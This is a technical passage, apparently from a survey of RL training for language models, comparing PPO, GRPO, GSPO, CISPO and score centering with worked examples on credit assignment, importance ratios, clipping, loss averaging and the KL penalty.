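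| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, weighted | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but those for the base model are large. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response of the base model, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's. The benefit therefore comes from giving the right tokens more weight, not merely from making the weights uneven. The method added 6% to 9% to computing time. It requires a reward model with the same tokeniser as the policy, and it can't use a verifier because verifiers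 have no derivatives.

All the weights are positive, so this method would still reinforce both tokens of the response "Yes" with a reason. It could reduce the credit for "Yes" to a small part of the +0.1, but could not change that credit to −0.4.

### Whether finer credit is better

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding individual tokens can be too fine-grained. People judge sentences more than tokens when they decide whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. Splitting a noisy score among hundreds of tokens can then turn small errors in the reward model into large swings in training.

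Their method replaces each sentence with several variants and measures how the score changes. It uses these changes to divide the score among the sentences, with a formula from bargaining theory, and a small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. They trained Gemma-2-9B on human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses to those of a model trained with ordinary PPO in 53% of cases, and preferred the PPO model's in 36.5%. Against the attention method of Chan and colleagues, the split was 51.5% to 38%.

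Token-level methods were more likely to become unstable early in training, and some collapsed at high learning rates. This supports the warning about noise, but comparisons of the finished policies are less clear. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to a token-only version by only about 49% to 42%. The token-only version also reached a higher final reward than the sentence-only one. The sentence-level part of the method therefore seems to make training more stable, while the token-level part seems to contribute more to the final result. In the comparison of action sizes described earlier, short segments did better than either tokens or sentences.

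### PPO and methods without a value model

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO is a poor fit for RLHF. Because the score applies to the whole response and the transitions are fixed, they saw little need for techniques designed for problems with many uncertain steps, and they reported better results with methods based on REINFORCE. Zhong and colleagues also see a mismatch between PPO and whole-response rewards, but they change the rewards and keep the algorithm. They think PPO suits text but is held back by rewards that arrive only at the end.

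The two approaches also need different computing resources. As Lambert explains, PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. RLOO and GRPO don't need the value model, which may be as large as the policy, but they need several responses to each prompt, while PPO can learn from one. Generating several responses takes little computation when answers are short, but a lot when each attempt involves hours of work with tools.

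Later comparisons on maths found little difference in accuracy. Two of the comparisons in the table come from *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the experiments with in-context value learning.

| Model | Test | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 78.9% | 79.6% |
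| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC 2023 | 55.1% | 58.1% |

These results support Ahmadian and colleagues on the practical question, since an ordinary value model added computation without improving accuracy. This may be because value models tend to predict the group average. *Hista and Numca* also cites DeepSeek's finding that PPO worked better with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95, which fits because λ = 1 limits the effect of a bad value model's errors.

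But token-level credit may still be useful. With the in-context value model, PPO reached 70.3% on AMC 2023, 12 points above GRPO. The stronger claim in *Back to Basics*, that modelling single tokens is unnecessary, seems to hold only when there are no good estimates of what each token contributes.

### How averaging the loss affects length

Even credit can still treat tokens unequally, depending on how the training program averages the loss. Lambert describes three common ways.

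- Averaging per response, as in standard GRPO, first averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses.
- Averaging per token, as in DAPO, adds up the losses of all tokens in the batch and divides by their total number.
- Dividing by a fixed length, as in Dr. GRPO, adds up the losses in each response and divides by the same constant every time, usually the maximum length.

Suppose a batch contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, both with an advantage of −1, and the maximum length is 1,000. Each token then has the following weight.

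| Averaging | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | 1/200 | 1/800 |
| Per token | 1/500 | 1/500 |
| Fixed length | 1/2000 | 1/2000 |

The policy gradient adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by the length of the response. Dividing by a fixed length changes only the step size, not the direction of the gradient. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch also nearly preserves the direction, because every response in the batch has the same divisor, which varies only between batches.

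Averaging per response changes the objective. In the table, each token of the long wrong answer gets only a quarter of the penalty, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Among correct answers, averaging favors shorter ones because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement.

Samineni and colleagues looked for this pattern while training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, correct responses became slightly longer, while incorrect ones first became shorter and then much longer. When they trained only on correct responses, the lengths of both kinds stayed about the same. They conclude that the growing length of reasoning in models such as DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek attributed to reflection and self-checking, is mainly a side effect of how training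 distributes credit.

The experiment supports a link between length and penalties for wrong answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of even credit, which gives every token in a response the same credit, from the effect of dividing by length. Without the division, even credit follows the gradient of the expected score on average and has no built-in preference for long errors. Longer responses can also become more common because extra reasoning leads to more correct answers. The two explanations can both be true, and averaging alone would not produce the slight rise in the length of correct responses.

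No method of averaging is best in all cases. When every token has equal weight, long responses influence the batch more than short ones. Lambert also notes that many programs split a batch into smaller parts and add up the gradients from each, which can reverse the balance between short and long responses.

### The argument that GRPO is filtered imitation

Samineni and colleagues make a more general argument about training with a verifier. They hold that the usual description of text generation is so simple that GRPO is reinforcement learning mostly in name. Their premises are:

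1. A state contains only the prompt and the policy's own past actions.
2. Transitions are fixed, since each action just appends a token.
3. The only reward comes at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
4. Every token gets the same share of the credit.

They conclude from these that writing a response is a single choice, as in the response-level view, and that GRPO then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered responses.

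To derive the second conclusion, they drop the KL penalty and assume that no update is large enough to reach GRPO's limit. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage $A^+$ and all incorrect ones share a negative advantage $A^-$. Leaving out the correction for slightly outdated samples, the gradient becomes

$$A^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; A^- \sum_{\text{incorrect}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

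The first sum is ordinary supervised learning on correct responses, and the second is the same with the sign reversed. The paper's alternative method replaces the two advantages with equal weights of +1 and −1 and skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model and task | Before | GRPO | Correct and incorrect | Correct only |
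|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.1% | 55.9% | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.1% | 84.6% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.0% | 56.0% | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The results are mostly close. The main exception in the table is the larger Qwen model on Countdown, where GRPO beat training on correct responses alone by 18 points. On MATH-500, which none of the models had trained on, the Llama model scored 49.4% with the alternative method and 34.0% with GRPO, below its 40.8% before training.

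The theory of baselines predicts these close results. Weights of +1 and −1 are the same as rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5, multiplied by 2. Apart from the filter and the averaging over length, the alternative method is therefore REINFORCE with a fixed baseline. Its expected gradient for a prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's, but the two methods differ in noise and in how much weight they give each prompt. So the experiment shows that GRPO's particular way of computing advantages matters little on these tasks. But it supports calling the alternative method reinforcement learning as much as it supports calling GRPO imitation.

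**States made of past actions.** When a model writes a single response without tools, the state consists only of the prompt and the tokens so far. Writing the response is still a sequence of decisions, as solving a Rubik's cube is. The cube's state also depends only on the starting position and the turns so far, the transitions are fixed, and the reward comes at the end, but some positions are closer to the solution than others. Likewise, the state after "No" is worth 1.5 and the state after "Yes" only 0.5. Many sequences of turns lead to the same position of the cube, whereas different token sequences always lead to different text states. Experience with one text state therefore helps with another only if the network detects a similarity between them.

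Transitions are no longer fixed once a tool or a user adds text. The policy can then change its plan in response, which it could not do if it chose the whole response at once. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again in such tasks, because searching the web and running code are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. None of the experiments by Samineni and colleagues involve tools.

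Basic training with a verifier gives one reward, at the end of the response. In PPO, the KL penalty usually adds a small deduction at every token. GRPO also has a version that rewards separate reasoning steps, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. A reward model still gives its reward at the end, but it doesn't sort responses into just two kinds. The four responses about 91 scored 0, 1, 1 and 3. A filter would need a cut-off, and giving equal weight to all responses on the same side of it would lose the difference between a bare "Yes" and a plain "No", or between a plain "No" and the best answer. The derivation therefore doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, though GRPO can still be written as supervised learning in which each response has its own weight.

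The conclusion that writing is a single choice depends mostly on the premise that every token gets equal credit, which describes the algorithm, not the task. The premise fails when a value model gives tokens different credit. Samineni and colleagues can reply that PPO, which uses a value model, did no better in their tests than GRPO, which doesn't. The finding that value models' estimates tend towards the group average supports this reply. But a more accurate value model raised the score on AIME 2025 from 19.0% to 29.3%, which suggests that equal credit discards useful information about individual steps.

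Training on correct responses is a form of imitation, but lowering the probability of a bad response is not. How much these negative examples matter depends on the task. Training only on incorrect responses raised the smaller Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 0.1% to 55.3%, probably because it could already solve many of the problems but did not give its answers in the required form. On Countdown, the same method left both Qwen models at 0%. Zhu and colleagues succeeded with negative examples alone, but their model could also already do the task well.

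The alternative method also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because it draws new responses from the current policy throughout training. The data therefore change as the policy improves, and correct responses that were once rare can become common enough to learn from. Samineni and colleagues accept this and attribute the value of reinforcement learning to sampling and filtering, not to credit assignment. A Llama model with 1 billion weights solved no Countdown problems before training, and none after training with GRPO or either alternative, because all three methods need some correct responses to reinforce.

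## Limiting each update: probability ratios and clipping

The policy gradient is an average over responses that the current policy writes. Each update changes the policy, so strictly it should write new responses before the next update. But writing responses is the slow part of training, because a model writes one token at a time, whereas it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response in a single pass. Extra hardware lets it write more responses at once but doesn't make a long one finish sooner, as Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Developers therefore sample a large batch, split it into minibatches and make an update on each. The company MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch when it trained the model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

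After the first update, the policy being trained is no longer the one that sampled the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeating ordinary policy-gradient steps on the same samples often damages the policy.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each old sample a weight. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the responses and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, then

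$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\right]$$

The fraction is the probability ratio, so a response that has become twice as likely since sampling counts double. The equation holds as long as the old policy could have generated every response that the new one can.

In the earlier update for "Is 91 a prime number?", the responses with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 3 had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 before the update, and their ratios afterwards are 0.68, 0.92, 1.19 and 1.61. The average of the old scores, weighted by these ratios, is 0.3 × 0.68 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.92 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.19 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.61 × 3, or 1.12. This is the new policy's expected score, calculated without sampling any responses from the new policy.

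### PPO's clipped objective

PPO uses a ratio for each token, $r_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and multiplies it by the token's advantage $A_t$, which comes from a value model or a group of responses. It also removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. For each token, training tries to raise

$$L_t = \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

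The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling and now has 0.13, so its ratio is 1.3. The table also shows the case where the probability has fallen to 0.07.

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | $L_t$ | Effect of this token on the next update |
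|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | None |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 | Raises its probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, $L_t$ is constant, so its gradient is zero. The token's probability has already moved as far as the limit allows in the direction indicated by its advantage. In the other two rows, the probability has moved in the opposite direction, usually because updates on other responses changed the same weights, and PPO still corrects it.

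Even with clipping, one large step can move a token's probability ratio past 1.2, and updates on other tokens can push it further. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit on updates, the average score was −0.39, mainly because of one task with a very low score. A clip range of 0.2 gave 0.82, and ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70. The best alternative, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, gave 0.74. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about the right setting for a language model.

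PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, which works poorly with a large vocabulary. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare two tokens. One rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it although hardly any probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, and PPO doesn't clip it, although nearly a fifth of the total probability has moved to other tokens. A token that starts above 0.83 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can't exceed 1, and fine-tuned language models often give one token that much. Qi and colleagues propose limiting the absolute shift in probability instead, and report more stable training than with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model.

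### One full training iteration

With PPO and a reward model, an iteration runs in this order.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt, and the program stores the probability of every sampled token.
3. The reward model reads each finished response and gives it a score.
4. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The KL penalty depends on the difference.
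5. The value model predicts the reward to come at each token, and the program computes the advantages from these predictions and the rewards.
6. The program splits the responses into minibatches. For each one, the policy computes the current probabilities of the sampled tokens, the program forms the ratios and the clipped objective, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights. The value model gets an update too.
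7. After the last minibatch, the program discards the responses and gives the new weights to the software that writes the next batch.

All four networks stay in memory, but training updates only the policy and the value model. The old policy doesn't need a separate network because its stored probabilities are enough. However, large systems generate responses and compute gradients with separate programs, and each program holds a copy of the policy. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning turn off the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model.

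In a typical run with a verifier, Zheng, Lin and colleagues made each update on 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and sampled up to eight times that many in one batch.

### One ratio per token or one per response

Because the reward is for the whole response, the importance-sampling equation uses the probability ratio of the whole response. That ratio is the product of the token ratios, so small changes compound. If a response has 1,000 tokens and each has become 1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.01, but the response ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each token has become 1% less likely, the response ratio is about 0.00004. In a batch of 1,000 responses, one with a ratio of 21,000 would carry about 95% of the total weight if the others all had a ratio of 1.

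This is the bad case, in which all the changes point the same way. If each token's probability moved up or down by 1% at random, most response ratios would lie between about 0.7 and 1.3. But training pushes token probabilities in consistent directions, and responses can be much longer than 1,000 tokens.

Token ratios stay close to 1, so their updates are much less noisy. But they correct only the choice of the next token, not how often the policy reaches the text before it. In the prime-number example, the update made a reason after "Yes" more likely, with a ratio of 1.15, but made "Yes" less likely, with a ratio of 0.80, so the whole response has a ratio of 0.92. Token ratios give the reason more weight than it had at sampling, even though the new policy writes this response less often. Han and Hu show that token ratios give an unbiased gradient for a different objective, which scores the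 new policy's token choices in texts that the old policy wrote.

### The token-level objective as an approximation

In December 2025, Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, showed when this different objective is good enough. Write each token ratio as $r_t = 1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is its deviation from 1. The ratio of the whole response is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \cdots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

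If the deviations are small, their products are much smaller, and the approximation leaves them out. Putting it into the response-level objective and taking the gradient gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(x,y)\Big(1 + \sum_t \delta_t\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t r_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The constant 1 has zero gradient, and $\nabla \delta_t = \nabla r_t = r_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The right side is the REINFORCE gradient with each token's term multiplied by its ratio. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation of the response-level one, and their gradients are equal when the two policies are identical.

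The longer the response, the smaller the deviations must be for the approximation to hold. If each of 1,000 tokens is 0.01% more likely, the exact gradient weights each token by 1.105 and the approximation weights it by 1.0001, an error of about 10%. At 1% each, the weights are about 21,000 and 1.01, so the approximation is useless.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the worst-case error in the expected reward. For a response of 4,096 tokens with a small difference between the policies at every token, the classical formula gives an error of up to 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Their tighter formulas reduce this to between 4 and 8, which is still above the maximum reward. Real errors are probably far smaller, but these formulas don't guarantee that an update on long responses improves the policy.

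Zheng, Lin and colleagues state two conditions for the approximation to hold. The policy must not have changed much since it sampled the responses, and the sampling and training software must give nearly the same probabilities for the same weights. Each condition corresponds to one factor of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

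Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the sampling software computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy as the training software computes it. Suppose the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.100, the training software gives it 0.104 with the same weights, and later updates raise the training software's probability to 0.130. The total ratio of 1.3 is then the software mismatch, 1.04, times the change from the updates, 1.25.

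### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Developers choose sampling software for speed and training software for accurate gradients. The sampling software often stores numbers with fewer bits. Even with the same number format, computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a four-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. Sampling handles one new token at a time and training handles a whole response in parallel, which can change the order of additions.

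Mixture-of-experts models magnify these differences. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference or an update can switch the token to another expert. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after one update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different.

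Changing how the software does its arithmetic can remove some of the mismatch. In *MiniMax-M1*, the probabilities from the two kinds of software had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the reward did not rise in training. The paper traced the problem to the layer that produces the logits. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward then rose. Software that always adds numbers in the same order also helps, but it uses the hardware less efficiently.

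Large systems keep sampling during training, so delays add a further difference between the policy that generated the tokens and the one being updated. A single response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. In tasks with tools, some episodes take minutes and others days, so waiting for all of them to finish before training would leave most of the hardware idle.

### The Qwen team's experiments

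Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested their two conditions on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They sampled with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones to make the mismatch large. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

They began with a single update per batch, which left only the software mismatch. REINFORCE with token ratios and a group baseline was the most stable method and gave the best results. When they left out the ratios, training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but gave worse results, which is consistent with their derivation because the division changes the objective.

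With two, four or eight updates per batch, the ratios alone no longer kept training stable. It also required clipping and routing replay, which fixes the choice of experts. Reusing the experts that the training software chose for the old policy worked better with two updates per batch, while reusing those chosen by the sampling software worked better with four or eight. The drawback of routing replay is that it trains a slightly different policy from the one that will choose its own experts in use. It brought no benefit with a single update per batch.

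All the stable runs reached similar peak accuracy, so the choice of method seems to affect whether training stays stable more than how good the final model is.

### Capping or discarding large ratios

PPO's clipping handles real changes in the policy better than numerical errors. Suppose rounding switches a token to another expert, so that the sampling software gives it a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9. The ratio is then 900. Li and colleagues point out that PPO does not clip this ratio if the advantage is negative, because the token looks like a bad one that has become much more likely. The table shows the factor by which several methods multiply the gradient of such a token's log-probability, using an upper limit of 1.2 for all of them.

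| Method | Ratio 1.3, advantage +1 | Ratio 1.3, advantage −1 | Ratio 900, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance sampling | 1.3 | −1.3 | −900 |
| PPO clipping | 0 | −1.3 | −900 |
| Truncated weights | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Masked weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truncated importance sampling caps a token's weight but keeps the token, while masking drops the token. Both reduce noise but introduce some bias. In practice, the cap is usually higher than 1.2. Marek and Ryabinin used 2 as an example, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues used a cap of 5 in addition to clipping.

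CISPO, the algorithm in *MiniMax-M1*, also caps the weight instead of clipping the token. The team noticed that words such as "Wait" and "However", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, were rare in the base model, so one update could raise their ratios past the limit. PPO-style clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch. With CISPO, these tokens keep contributing to the updates. On AIME 2024 problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CISPO needed half as many steps to match the results of DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit. MiniMax still used CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

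Zheng, Lin and colleagues disagree, because their own runs without clipping collapsed when they made several updates per batch. Those runs used a weight cap of 5 and a mixture-of-experts model with a large mismatch, so they do not test CISPO directly. Keeping every token may be safe only when the mismatch is small.

### Clipping whole responses

GSPO, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in July 2025, returns to one ratio per response but takes its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

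$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO's ratio for a response is the geometric mean of its token ratios. For 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, the mean is 1.01, while the product is about 21,000. These means vary much less than single-token ratios, so the clip range is far narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the GSPO paper's experiments. If a response's ratio falls outside this range on the side that PPO would clip, GSPO discards the whole response.

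GSPO discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, but it learned faster from the same number of prompts. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model stably without routing replay, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that token ratios are mostly noise, because each is based on a single sampled token, and that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

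Because of the root, GSPO's weight is not the one that importance sampling requires. This may not matter much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but dropped the weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The clipping range is so narrow that the weights of most remaining responses are probably close to 1, so the benefit comes from discarding responses.

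*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that an average can hide local changes. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 1.3 and the others are unchanged, the average is 1.00026, and GSPO keeps the response. If every token has a ratio of 1.0005, GSPO can discard the response, although no single token has changed much. The Qwen team's December paper, which has the same lead author as GSPO, went back to clipping single tokens and found that this worked decently. At least while the policies stay close, its derivation also counters the earlier argument that token ratios don't fit a reward for the whole response.

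### Score centering

Small rounding differences between the training and sampling software can ruin reinforcement learning, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin trace this to a systematic drift. Suppose every response has an advantage of +1, so there is nothing to learn. The training software gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, but the sampling software gives it 0.62. With a step size of 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.4 when the policy samples it and falls by 0.6 otherwise. The average change is 0.62 × 0.4 − 0.38 × 0.6 = +0.02, but it would be zero if the two probabilities matched.

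The policy therefore moves towards the sampling software's probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the text stays the same, so this movement ends once the model matches it. In reinforcement learning, the sampling software receives the new weights and its probabilities are again slightly too high, so the error builds up with every step. A group baseline reduces the drift but does not remove it, because the average advantage is still positive after a response begins promisingly.

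Score centering subtracts the drift. The name uses "score" in its statistical sense, the gradient of a log-probability, and has nothing to do with the reward model's score. If $q$ is the policy in the sampling software, each token contributes

$$A \Big( \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \sum_v q(v \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \Big)$$

In the example, the sum for the logit of "Yes" is 0.02. The changes become +0.38 and −0.62, and their weighted average is 0.62 × 0.38 − 0.38 × 0.62 = 0. This calculation uses no ratio, so rare tokens can't produce extreme weights.

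The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and storing every token's probability for a large batch could take 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest using the training software. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths while storing the sampling software's numbers with fewer and fewer bits.

| Sampling software | No correction | Truncated weights | Score centering |
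|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | – | – |
| Part of its memory in 4-bit | Collapsed | 51% | 52% |
| Coarser 8-bit and 4-bit formats | Under 5% | 12% | 30% |

The figures are accuracy on the training problems. A run of this length needed no correction with an ordinary 8-bit sampler. The other two settings use a deliberately severe mismatch as a substitute for much longer training with a milder one. In tests on a smaller model, PPO kept working with an outdated sampling policy but collapsed under rounding errors. The method of Qi and colleagues collapsed at all three levels of artificial noise.

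Score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked weights when the sampling policy was up to 64 updates old. Similarly, Han and Hu show theoretically that capped token ratios need score centering to remove a bias, while response ratios with a group baseline do not.

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Score Centering* that score centering can still fail in tasks with many steps. The method scores a token according to how the sampling policy would continue after it. In a survival game, gathering a resource has little value if the sampling policy rarely uses it, even if the new policy would. They added a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. In a simulated online shop, score centering with truncated weights scored 52%, and the penalty raised this to 75%, the same as importance sampling with PPO-style clipping. In BabyAI, a navigation game, their method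 scored almost ten times as high as the best alternative. Estimating the sum from extra sampled tokens also gave them better results than using the top 128, whereas Marek and Ryabinin had found the top 128 as good as the full vocabulary.

### Whether the results apply to reward models

Nearly all the language-model evidence on these methods comes from tasks where a program computes the reward, such as maths, coding, puzzles and games. *MiniMax-M1* is a partial exception because its model was also trained on about 25,000 tasks with a generative reward model, but it compared CISPO with other algorithms only on maths.

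The causes of instability should be the same with a reward model, because importance sampling and the first-order approximation work for any score of a complete response, and the software mismatch arises before the response is scored. The severity could differ. Drift grows with the average advantage, and the worst-case error grows with the largest possible reward. Verifier rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range unless developers normalise them. But ordinary chat responses are usually much shorter than the 32,768 tokens that Zheng, Lin and colleagues allowed, so small deviations multiply over fewer tokens. The ranking of the methods under a learned reward is therefore uncertain.

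None of these methods corrects a reward model's mistakes. The MiniMax team found that its reward model preferred longer answers regardless of quality, so the team had to monitor response length and recalibrate the reward model during training. Clipping also limits change only relative to the policy that sampled the current batch. A token's probability could rise by 20% in each of ten iterations, from 0.10 to 0.62, without PPO ever clipping the ratio.

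## The penalty for moving away from the original model

The KL penalty discourages gradual drift by comparing the policy with the reference model, a copy saved before reinforcement learning. Because this copy normally stays the same throughout training, the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved in total, however slowly.

### Measuring the distance

The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

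$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

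The order of the two models matters because the penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses. The penalty is large if the policy often writes something the reference model almost never writes. Dropping a response adds less. If the reference model writes a response 30% of the time, the policy can stop writing it completely for a penalty of 0.36 nats.

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

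$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO can therefore apply the penalty to each token separately. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write each token's reward as $-\beta$ times its log-ratio, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and add the reward model's score at the last token.

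Suppose training on "Is 91 a prime number?" has raised the probability of starting with "No" from 0.4 to 0.717, and the probability of then giving a reason from 0.25 to 0.711. The log-ratios are 0.58 and 1.05. With $\beta = 1$, "No" receives a reward of −0.58, and the reason receives the response's score of 3 minus 1.05, or 1.95. The total reward is therefore 1.37 instead of 3. A token that is less likely than in the reference model has a negative log-ratio, so the policy receives a bonus for sampling it.

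### Reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep text coherent. Their labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and a policy trained on that reward alone would start producing nonsense. The penalty kept the policy close to a model trained on books, so its continuations stayed readable and on topic.

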